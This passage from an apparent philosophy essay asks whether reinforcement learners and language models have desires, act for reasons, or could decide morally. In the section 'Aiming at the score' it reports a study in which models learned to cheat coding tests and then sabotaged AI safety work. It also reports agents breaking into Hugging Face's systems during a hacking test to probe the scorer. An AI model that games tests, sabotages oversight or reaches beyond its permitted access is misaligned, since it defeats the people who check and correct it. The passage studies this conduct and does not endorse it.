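So the label "model-free" describes how engineers trained a system, not how the trained system chooses. If searching ahead is enough for acting for reasons, the Sokoban network is a candidate, but its preference for short routes shows that we must be careful about which reasons we attribute to it. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so shorter routes earned more. Yet the numbers in the grids don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it builds routes from both ends and the shorter one joins up first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A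 route's shortness is a good reason to take it, and it explains why training produced a network like this. But the network doesn't seem to represent shortness, so it may push a box right because a target lies that way without ever choosing a route because it is short.

Bush and colleagues caution that it is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is played on a grid, so it suits a network whose activity is also laid out as a grid.

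### Is searching ahead enough?

*Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) defines an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if it took one action or another. The definition applies to machines as well as living things. The model-based robot seems to meet it, since it works out where the right-hand door would have taken it even when it goes left. The Sokoban network plausibly meets it too, because when two routes are equally good it briefly represents both before one suppresses the other. The cart doesn't meet it, although Butlin counts the cart as an agent.

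Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, would also not count the cart as an agent. They call their notion of agency minimal, but it requires actions grounded in beliefs and desires, coherent with a model of the world, and traceable to causes inside the system.

Dung thinks that dividing systems into agents and non-agents leaves out too much. He rates them on five dimensions: how far they pursue goals, how far they act without prompting and learn for themselves, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. A bacterium gets a low score on the first three and zero on planning. A program that plays video games plans better than a bacterium but affects only a virtual world.

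Dung is an interpretationist about the lowest level of goal pursuit, so on his view only a system's behaviour determines whether it pursues goals at that level. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that purely behavioural accounts require coherence. If someone rewrote the model-based robot's reward table at random every morning, the robot would choose well each day by that day's numbers, but its behaviour over a month would show no pattern for a goal to explain. Someone who thinks the robot really contains representations can still hold that it has goals.

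Dung disagrees with Butlin about acting for reasons. He says that choosing by the predicted value of outcomes is just a more advanced way of pursuing goals, which his first dimension already covers. When a person reaches for a cup, their brain may predict the results of several arm movements and select one, but the person can't reflect on these calculations, and we wouldn't normally say that they chose the angle of their elbow for a reason. This example weakens Butlin's view less than it seems to, because the brain's calculations belong to a small part of someone who has other reasons for wanting the cup. The robot's search selects everything it does, so there is no larger agent whose reasons we would be overlooking.

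On a more demanding view, the agent must also be aware of its reasons *as* reasons. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes such actions from intelligent but unreflective ones, in which the agent cares only about the outcome and need not be capable of caring whether what it does is reasonable. The model-based robot's trip to the study is unreflective. There is a reason for the trip, and the robot's representation of that reason causes it, but the robot has no attitude to the reason itself.

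If acting for a reason always required awareness of that reason, a dog that digs where it buried a bone would not be acting for a reason, and perhaps neither would a two-year-old reaching for a biscuit. People also do many things for reasons without thinking about them, as when a driver brakes for a cat. A defender of the demanding view can say that the driver *could* consider her reason afterwards and decide that it was a bad one because a lorry was close behind. Dung claims only that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is sufficient for acting for reasons, and he leaves open whether there is another way.

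Butlin's claim is also limited. He assumes that agency takes several forms and says only that this one may reasonably be called action for reasons. On that reading, the model-based robot acts for reasons, but only reasons relative to whatever ranks highly in its reward table. Many philosophers think blame requires the ability to respond to moral reasons, and that would take more.

The robot also has no way to question its goals. Suppose an engineer set the reward for coffee to 10 when they meant to type 1. The robot would change its route if it discovered that the kitchen was locked or that coffee had stopped earning anything. But like the cart, it has nothing to check its reward against, so it could not suspect a mistake. Dung suggests that explicit reasoning in words could be evidence that a machine can reflect on its reasons, but neither this robot nor the Sokoban network uses words.

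## Do language models trained by reward want anything?

A language model can answer questions about what it wants, which neither the cart nor the Sokoban network can do. A chatbot may say that it wants to be helpful, or that it wants nothing. Neither answer is good evidence of whether it wants anything, because the model learned to write about wants from text by people who had them, and it would have learned this whether or not it had any itself. Its developers may also have rewarded one of the two answers.

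The cart's controller learned everything it does from reward, but a language model can already continue almost any text before its reward training starts. It will write that it wants gold if given the first page of a pirate's diary, or that it wants to be left alone if the diary is a hermit's. Reward then makes some continuations more likely, mostly those that suit a polite and capable assistant. If the finished model wants something, the want could come from the reward or from the earlier text. The model could also be writing the part of an assistant who wants things, without wanting them itself.

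In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have inner states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One example is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. By applying probes to the model's activity, the researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they left a quarter of the game's possibilities out of the training, the model played equally well in that quarter. It had apparently learned to represent the board because doing so helps to predict moves.

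A language model trained on ordinary text can probably represent many things it might want, including rewards, tests and the people who mark them. It is harder to show that the model is disposed to pursue any of them.

### Explaining what a model does

Interpretationists need a way to tell when attributing beliefs and desires explains behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald propose that a good explanation of this kind should make accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out. We could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, but we have no separate way of telling when an apple wants this, so the explanation predicts nothing. If a friend buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups, and nobody could work that out from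 the physics of her atoms.

Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu. It may answer that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the training text and an enormous number of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. We can predict most of the model's answers by saying that it believes Lu is a professor. Some mistakes wouldn't rule out this belief, just as slips of the tongue don't show that people lack beliefs. But if the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu and every other subject, Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists should conclude that it believes nothing.

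Their other argument is about names. A model asked for a story about Robespierre under an invented name might call him "Marion Starlight". A library can pass on names people have already given to things, but nobody had used this name for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. So either the new name refers to nobody, or the model had such an intention, or the theory is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

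Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions but draw the opposite conclusion. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She needn't think about which she means, as long as one of her two concepts of a bat leads her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model determines meaning in this way. Software first cuts text into fragments, many of which aren't words, and gives "bat" the same code in both senses. Training then teaches the model to predict fragments. When the model answers a question, the program picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. If a model intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the missing fragment.

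The point about codes is weak because it applies only to the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates a word's code using the words that came before it, so "bat" can have different codes after a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The point about training fits predicting text better than reinforcement learning. A program that passes its tests earns a reward even if it matches nothing anyone has written, so there is no missing fragment to predict. The point about inconsistent answers is more serious, including for interpretationists.

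Lederman and Mahowald's example of Lu is also much better evidence that the model has beliefs than that it has desires. To predict what the model will write about Lu, we need to know what it takes to be true of professors, but the only desire we need to assume is a willingness to answer.

### A single desire

Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024) starts from the same imbalance. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, such as whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and where an admirer should go to see the town where he married. The answers were consistent, and Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. By that standard, the model has millions of beliefs.

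It is much less clear what the model wanted. Frankish uses Daniel Dennett's method of attributing to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and then predicting that it will act sensibly on them. A dehydrated animal needs water, so we suppose it wants water and expect it to walk to a pond. A language model has no needs that informing or advising anyone would satisfy. But without any desire, its beliefs would give it no reason to write anything.

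Frankish proposes that the model has one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would be cooperative in a human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The source can change the rules, for example by asking for replies in verse. Frankish compares the model to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by supposing only that it wants to play chess. It doesn't play for fun or for the thrill of winning. He therefore calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires. In a footnote he says that training on human feedback improves a model's performance at the chat game. On his account, then, the reward doesn't give the model any other desire.

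Frankish appeals to needs in one part of his argument and to prediction in another. The model doesn't need to play the chat game any more than it needs to advise anyone. He attributes the desire to play because it is the simplest desire that predicts the model's replies. By that standard, he should accept further desires whenever they improve our predictions. He says that if we had only people's words as evidence, we might do as well to treat people as playing the chat game too, and that we credit them with more desires because of everything else they do.

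Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools. These agents divide a large job into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. This behaviour would be hard to predict by supposing that the agent only wants to keep up its end of a conversation. Frankish's conclusion therefore fits a chatbot better than a coding agent.

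### A goal written in a file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that *language agents* have desires on most theories of desire. A language agent is a program that adds memories, plans and goals to a language model, often as sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and keeps a record of what it observes. The program uses a language model to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met everyone in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and changed its plans to fit their answers.

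On the action theory, the resident wants the party because it is disposed to do whatever would bring one about if its beliefs were true. An interpretationist will add that only the aim of having the party connects all those conversations. Representationalists hold that a desire is an inner state that has content and causes behaviour in the right way, and the sentence in the file seems to be such a state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow for two exceptions. On the pleasure theory, the resident wants nothing if it isn't conscious. And some philosophers define desire by its role in the scientific theory of human minds in particular, and a program may have no state that plays that role.

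The reward theory is also hard to apply to them. The sentence about the party guides the resident's plans, but nothing in Smallville's design makes the party a source of reward. If the party goes well, the program records this, but the language model's weights don't change. The resident behaves much more like someone with a desire than the cart does, but the cart in training more plausibly has at least one thing the reward theory requires, a learning signal.

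Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that attraction might require only that the disposition arise in the normal way, by reasoning from one's basic goals. On this view, a language agent could be attracted to a party, but a Radioman who planned his whole day around switching on radios could also be attracted to doing so, which is implausible.

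The party was somebody else's idea, and Goldstein and Levinstein count this against such agents having desires, since their goals usually come from a user's instructions. But nobody chooses their first desires, so the ease with which a user can replace the goal is stronger evidence. If someone changed "party" to "funeral" in the file, the resident would presumably spend the day arranging a funeral with the same energy. A human assistant who switched that readily would probably have wanted neither event for its own sake, and we would look for a steadier desire behind both, such as a wish to keep the job. The language agent might have a steadier desire to do what the text asks, or it might have no desire at all.

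### Who is speaking?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can lead to very different behaviour. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist whom they cite on this point, describes chatbots as playing characters. If a chatbot says it has thought of an object for you to guess, it may not have settled on one. If you run the last step of the game again, it may reveal a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, the desires a chatbot expresses belong to the character it is playing rather than to the model, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't actually want the Scottish throne.

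Goldstein and Levinstein give two possible replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent that plays chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote in an earlier conversation. The wants would then be real but very short-lived. The other reply is that a single desire, perhaps to please the user, explains all the model's different answers. In that case, the model sometimes writes things it doesn't believe.

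The comparison with an actor doesn't support either reply. An actor wants things offstage, such as a good review, but a language model may have nothing beyond the characters it plays. If so, either the characters want things or nothing does. Researchers have begun to measure whether any preference persists when the wording, character and task change, which would help answer the question.

### Choosing between outcomes

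In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because models often favour an option for its position.

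They then tried to find a set of numbers, or *utilities*, that would reproduce the choices. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and an amount of random variation σ², and assumed that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a difference into a probability. If every σ² is 0.5 and three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, the model should choose the first over the second 84 per cent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should choose the first over the third 98 per cent of the time. A model that answered at random, or that went round in circles, would not fit this pattern.

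Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Probes also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models. The researchers then wrote 20 short scenarios with two possible situations, each of which could lead to a good or a bad ending. Larger models tended to rate a situation according to how likely it was to end well, as they would if they valued it as a means to a good ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

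These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat unconnected opinions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) shows that they also hold for newer models. It tested seven models on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

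*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a single ranking with random variation cannot explain the inconsistencies in models' choices. If a model had one ranking and the same kind of variation affected every choice, then a model that usually chose x over y and y over z would choose x over z at least as reliably as it made either of the other choices. Every model tested broke this rule on every set of questions. Asked whom to sacrifice, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured picking the old woman over the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the instructions and the order of the options fixed, so changes in wording could not have caused them.

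Several rankings together can produce such a cycle even when each is consistent. Suppose three rankings each decide a third of a model's answers:

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

The model will then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. This could happen if the model answered as different characters on different occasions, or if one character cared about age, sex and occupation but weighted them differently from one answer to the next, much as people do.

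The two sets of findings can be partly reconciled. Many comparisons among the 500 outcomes must be easy, and a model can get nearly all of those right while being inconsistent about close ones. Predicting which option a model will favour is also easier than predicting how strongly. Together, the experiments suggest that models have fairly stable broad preferences but no single ranking that explains every answer.

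Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various things, instead of asking for choices. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $25 for a lamp, they should be willing to pay $15 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The models' answers departed from this rule so much that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise them. A model can therefore write fluently about what a person wants without keeping to one consistent account of it. This doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because the judgements were about somebody else's wants, but a model may treat questions about itself in the same way.

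### From answers to actions

All of these experiments measure what models say they would choose. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is some evidence that the preferences aren't a product of the "A" or "B" format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* covers experiments on models' behaviour as well as their answers, and reports a gap between the two. On the action theory, that gap counts against calling the preferences desires.

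The best-known numbers in *Utility Engineering* need particular care. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They didn't get this figure by asking directly, and they note that the model may deny any such preference if someone does ask. They fitted a curve to its choices between different numbers of lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b

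and worked out where the curves for two countries met. If a is the same for both countries, the rate of exchange depends on the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 1.15 and an a of 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth ten in the other. If a is only 0.25, the same difference makes it worth a hundred. But a measures how much the model responds to the number of lives, so a model that paid little attention to numbers would appear to have extreme prejudices. The bias could still be real, but the size of the ratio is a poor measure of how much the model cares about either group.

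An interpretationist has to ask which attribution better predicts the model's behaviour. If GPT-4o helped to run a hospital and favoured Japanese patients, the hidden ranking would explain this better than its denials would. If it treated patients equally, the ranking would describe only how it answers one kind of question.

### Aiming at the score

Language models are much better candidates than the cart for wanting reward itself. Reward can shape a system without becoming its aim, and Turner argued that it becomes an aim only if the system has thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. A language model could have such thoughts, because it was trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and ways of cheating on them.

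In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers taught a model ways of cheating on programming tasks, such as making a program stop early so that its tests appeared to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks where such tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging work on AI safety and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared.

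The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference. A desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage well either, because sabotage didn't help the model earn reward. The character view explains both findings more easily. In human writing, people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, whereas people who exploit a loophole with permission may be decent. Training may have strengthened a type of character along with the cheating. But the misconduct appeared in several settings, so the character was more persistent than a role played for one conversation.

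In July 2026, the question of motive arose outside a planned experiment. During a test of their hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. In August it judged that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

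If METR is right, the agents were pursuing something connected with their score, but we still don't know why. Knowing how the scorer worked would be useful to an agent that wanted a high score for its own sake, but also to one that wanted to do the task properly and was unsure what would count. An agent might also look for the scorer out of habit, because doing so had helped in training. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could tell the agents exactly how the scorer worked, then offer them a way to get a high score without doing the task, or to do the task without getting a high score.

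### What reward training adds

The preferences that researchers have measured best may have little to do with reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of models from different developers became more similar as the models got larger, and they suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. They also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay. GPT-4o's choices followed a *hyperbolic* curve, as people's tend to, on which the value of money falls quickly over the first few months and more slowly afterwards. The discount in the cart's reward formula follows a different curve because it takes off the same fraction at every step, so the model probably picked up its pattern from people's writing.

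Reward seems to change what models do over long tasks. A model that has only learned to predict text might follow a failed test with an apology, a joke or another failed test, since all of these occur in what people write. Rewarding it for code that passes makes it more likely to keep working until the code passes. For an interpretationist, this kind of change could give a model a desire, because a goal would now predict its behaviour across many obstacles. However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Raphaël Millière that current training on human preferences creates only shallow tendencies, which a change of prompt can disrupt.

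On the reward theory, the model's own representation of passing the tests would also have to help produce the learning signal. This is usually a difficulty because the score comes from outside the model as a finished number, as it did for the cart. A model that graded its own answers and learned from the grades would come closer to meeting the condition, as the robot with its own camera did.

A frozen language model can still adapt within a conversation. When a coding agent reads that a test has failed, it tries something else, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that adapting in this way can count as changing one's beliefs. For it also to count as learning from reward, as a reward theorist might hope, something inside the model would have to work as a reward prediction error and change what the model does next. Reading about a failure isn't the same as having such a signal, just as a person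 doesn't learn to fear dogs whenever they read that someone was bitten. Researchers could look for the signal with probes, as they did for plans in the Sokoban network.

Researchers could also give a model the same choices before and after its reward training, using many wordings and having it play many characters, and test whether it would give up anything to get what it chose. A preference that appeared only after the reward training and persisted across the wordings and characters would be much better evidence of a want than a chatbot's statement that it wants to help.

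## What would a machine need in order to decide morally?

A machine could want things and still not care about anyone. Suppose two robots each find a wallet and return it to its owner. The first does so because its training rewarded it for handing in wallets. The second works out that the owner can't pay her rent without the money, and returns the wallet because her loss matters to it. A bystander would see no difference between the two robots' actions.

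The bystander might see a difference the next day. If someone leaves a passport on a bench, the first robot may roll past because a passport isn't a wallet. The second would pick it up, since losing a passport can be just as bad. But engineers could train the first robot on passports, umbrellas and house keys until the two robots behaved alike in every case anyone had tried. They would still act for different reasons. An action has *moral worth* if the agent earns credit for doing it for the right reasons. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges children the fair price only to protect his business does the right thing but earns no moral credit.

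### Wanting what is right

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that an action has moral worth if it comes from an intrinsic desire for what is in fact right or good, and the agent thinks of what is right or good under suitable concepts. They don't say which things are right or good. Unlike many defenders of desire-based accounts, they also don't require that the agent would approve of the desire or would keep it if fully rational.

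They apply this to Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes he is doing wrong. As Richard Holton explains in his review of *In Praise of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think Huck deserves praise because he intrinsically wants people to treat everybody with respect. He also wants to uphold the slave owner's property rights, but he doesn't act on that desire. If he acted only on a desire never to hand a friend to the authorities, he would deserve no praise, because the same desire would lead him to shield a friend who was planning something dreadful.

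The concepts also matter in the wallet example. A robot that intrinsically desires wallets and their owners to be in the same place could satisfy this desire by returning the wallet, but also by dragging the owner to it.

On this account, a machine needs an intrinsic desire, concepts that direct that desire at something of moral importance, and enough knowledge to recognise instances of it. If the reward theory is right, the machine's own representation of a person's loss, for example, must help to produce its learning signal. The machine needn't feel anything or deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that acting for a reason can't always involve deliberating first, because deliberating is itself an action, so each deliberation would need another before it. Holton thinks this argument has some force but that opponents have several possible replies. For instance, they could say that an agent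 must be *able* to deliberate, even if she doesn't do so every time.

Holton's main objection concerns addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder compare a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does the same to watch a football match. Most people judge the first slightly less harshly. Yet addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing, and the addict seems to want the drug far more than to do right. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts act largely from habit, and that their cravings are out of proportion to their desires. Holton is unconvinced. He suggests that people may also have desires that come from judging what would be best, however unrewarding it is, and that self-control may depend on these desires. If so, a machine with only reward-based desires would lack something that moral restraint requires.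 Holton admits this is speculative.

### Duty, judgement and feeling

Kant would not give the second robot credit either, if it acted only out of concern for the owner. He held that helping people out of sympathy has no moral worth unless one also helps because it is one's duty. A common defence of this view is that sympathy leads to right action only by luck. In Barbara Herman's example, a kind person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and helps.

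A Kantian machine would have to represent returning the wallet as something it must do, and that thought would have to be enough to make it act, even if it didn't care about the owner's loss. AI Impacts also asks for more than good behaviour, arguing that a machine both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. It defines these as judgements about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense". On this definition, a model that predicted which actions people would call right wouldn't yet be making moral judgements, because its predictions would be about what people would say.

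The museum example doesn't refute Arpaly and Schroeder, since a desire to help anyone with a heavy load isn't a desire for what is right under a suitable concept. Huck is a harder case for the Kantian, because he thinks his duty is to turn Jim in. Duty can also seem the wrong motive. Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who is grateful for a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came only out of duty.

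Other philosophers think that deciding morally requires both good motives and practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case. Suppose the wallet belongs to a violent man and contains a slip of paper with the new address of the woman who left him. A wise finder would at least remove the slip. A robot that wanted owners to have their wallets back would leave it there unless it understood what the address meant, and nobody could list in advance everything a wallet might contain.

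Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, propose writing moral principles as algorithms and revising them as problems appear. In their example, an algorithm allocating donated kidneys prioritises patients in better general health. Someone checks the results and finds that this reasonable-seeming principle disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. People then change the principle and test it again, until the principles and their considered judgements agree. In the case of the wallet, this method would probably work only after somebody had been harmed and people had noticed the problem, whereas a machine with practical wisdom would notice the problem itself.

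Emotion is another candidate. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, write that concerns about moral machines often centre on the plausible claim that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions depend on. If the second robot has to feel something for the owner, we would need to know whether any machine feels anything, and we couldn't learn that from its skill at planning. But feeling may not always be necessary. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing for a patient and still treat him well because he is in pain.

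Emotion may matter more for how people first come to care. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) describes a theory that children find other people's distress unpleasant from the start, and so come to dislike hitting, insulting and deceiving people. Psychopaths respond less to signs of distress, and also have difficulty learning to avoid actions with unpleasant results of any kind. If this theory is right, a machine might need some equivalent of this response to distress, at least during training.

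### Pushing a man and flipping a switch

Burr and Keeling distinguish three meanings of "moral reasoning": reasoning as the correct moral theory demands, reasoning impartially about everyone's interests, and reasoning with concepts such as fairness and duty as people actually do. They concentrate on the last because they discuss research on building machines that think like people. Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett have each explained this kind of reasoning in terms of reinforcement learning.

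Their main examples are two imaginary accidents. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people would sacrifice one person for five in the first case, but few would in the second.

An earlier explanation was that reason favours saving the five in both cases, while the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotion against doing so. Cushman considers this too crude because both responses involve thought and feeling. Someone who chooses to save five people must care about them as well as count them, and the reaction against pushing depends on understanding in detail who is doing what to whom. Cushman proposes instead that the reaction against pushing comes from the value attached to the action itself, and the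 choice to save the five from the value attached to its outcome.

A model-free learner assigns a low value to pushing people because it has usually led to tears and punishment, whatever it would achieve this time. Flipping a switch has no such history. A model-based learner compares one death with five in both cases. The two systems therefore give the same answer about the switch but different answers about the push, which explains why the footbridge case feels harder.

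Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, treats the systems as experts whose votes add up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let each death count as −1, and suppose that someone's model-free system gives −6 to pushing a person and 0 to flipping a switch. Flipping the switch then scores −1 + 0 = −1, and pushing the man scores −1 − 6 = −7. Doing nothing scores −5 in both cases. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

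P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(V(nothing) − V(act)))

This person would flip the switch 98 per cent of the time and push the man 12 per cent of the time. Crockett also includes a *Pavlovian* system, a fixed tendency to hold back when expecting something bad, which makes doing nothing more likely. It may respond more strongly to the push, because physical contact brings screams and gore to mind.

People also object more to harming someone as a means than as a side effect. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the death of the worker on the side track does nothing to save the five. To separate this from the effect of physical contact, Crockett considers a version in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the man on the bridge. People judge flipping this switch worse than diverting the trolley, although nobody pushes anyone in either case. Cushman attributes the difference to the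 trapdoor plan's subgoal, "harm a person", because adopting this subgoal has usually turned out badly.

Crockett thinks instead that people tend to stop following a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. Suppose that each life counts for 1 and that this tendency halves the weight of everything on the branch where the death occurs. Diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, because the rescue of the five is on a separate branch. Opening the trapdoor is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2, because the rescue depends on the death, so both are halved. With no halving, both actions would be worth 4.

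Cushman also uses this account to explain why people generally think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote, though the victim dies either way. He points out that model-free learning assigns values mainly to actions, so it can produce a strong reaction against poisoning but not against doing nothing.

### Criticisms and a later test

Cushman's evidence includes an experiment in which volunteers performed pretend harms, such as hitting a plastic doll against a table or "shooting" an experimenter with a replica gun. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. The effect was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar but harmless movements. They knew nobody would get hurt, so the aversion seems to be to the action itself. In another study, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely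 to condemn sacrificing one person for five, even when two years separated the questions. Being upset by seeing a footballer break his leg predicted that judgment weakly or not at all.

Ayars (2016) objects that people learn to dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. The stage knife seems to be an example, since an actor could hate using it without thinking that the play was immoral. Model-free learning doesn't explain what else is needed to turn an aversion into a moral judgement. The theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, but Ayars says there is little evidence that they do. Explaining why intentions matter also requires assumptions that lack support. Cushman's idea about subgoals, for example, assumes that people have learned a value for the subgoal of harming someone.

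In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, including Cushman, tested whether people use both model-based and model-free learning when they learn from the results of moral choices. In earlier versions of the task, people chose between meaningless symbols, and only the results mattered morally, such as an electric shock for somebody else. In this version, the choice was itself a dilemma. Each of 130 people made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens. Sending it left obeyed the railway's rules but might give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 per cent of those who catch it. Sending it right broke the rules and might kill one colleague. In 30 per cent of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the opposite way from the one chosen. Either track could turn out to be harmless.

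Suppose you send the wagon left, an error sends it right instead, and nobody gets hurt. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because a good outcome followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, because the right-hand track was safe.

When the computer worked, people repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good result and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. After a computer error, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent. Pure model-free learning would have produced a similar gap in both conditions, and pure model-based learning would have reversed the gap after an error. The gap instead disappeared, which suggests that people used a mixture of the two. In a model fitted to each person's choices, model-based learning had an average weight of 45 per cent.

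These differences are small, and Tahmasebi and colleagues concede that people may simply have learned which key to press or where to send the wagon. In this task, either kind of learning could also make people rely more on rules or more on costs and benefits, which complicates the idea that model-free learning leads people to follow rules and model-based learning leads them to weigh outcomes.

A machine with both systems might answer trolley problems as people do, but this wouldn't show that its reasons deserved credit. A robot that avoids pushing people only because pushing led to punishment is like the first wallet robot. Planning doesn't guarantee better reasons either, because, as Cushman notes, a model-based system could value its reputation or obeying the law above people's lives. If a robot planned ahead and returned a wallet because it expected witnesses to praise it, it would have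 the same reason as Kant's shopkeeper.

A machine that copied human judgement would also copy its faults. Burr and Keeling mention that people favour their own groups and help those nearby more readily than those far away, although distance seems morally irrelevant. They also warn that a machine whose reasoning differed too much from ours would probably be too inflexible for general use.

The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about learning. He argues that creatures can learn from experience abstract models of what causes what and of what is good or bad, and that these models can attune their feelings, as well as their thoughts, to other people. If he is right, a quick reaction against pushing someone could draw on a rich understanding of what such an action does to people, rather than being a mere habit. The second robot might have acquired its concern this way, by learning how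 losing money affects someone's life.

### The evaluative mind

Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes a more general claim that would make moral cognition easier to build. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) argues that minds continually assess things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. This process, which she calls *valuation*, happens automatically, without the person having to judge anything. It depends on goals and circumstances, so the same cup of coffee can have a high value in the morning and a low one at bedtime. Its function is to help the mind select what to look at, remember and do.

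Some of Haas's evidence comes from perception. If each eye is shown a different picture, people see the two alternately. When researchers associate one picture with a reward, people see it more, and when they associate it with a punishment, people see the other one more. Haas infers that even what we see depends partly on what we value. She doesn't accept the stronger claims that valuation guides every mental process or that it comes before all the others. A single counterexample would refute the first, and she thinks no evidence could refute the second.

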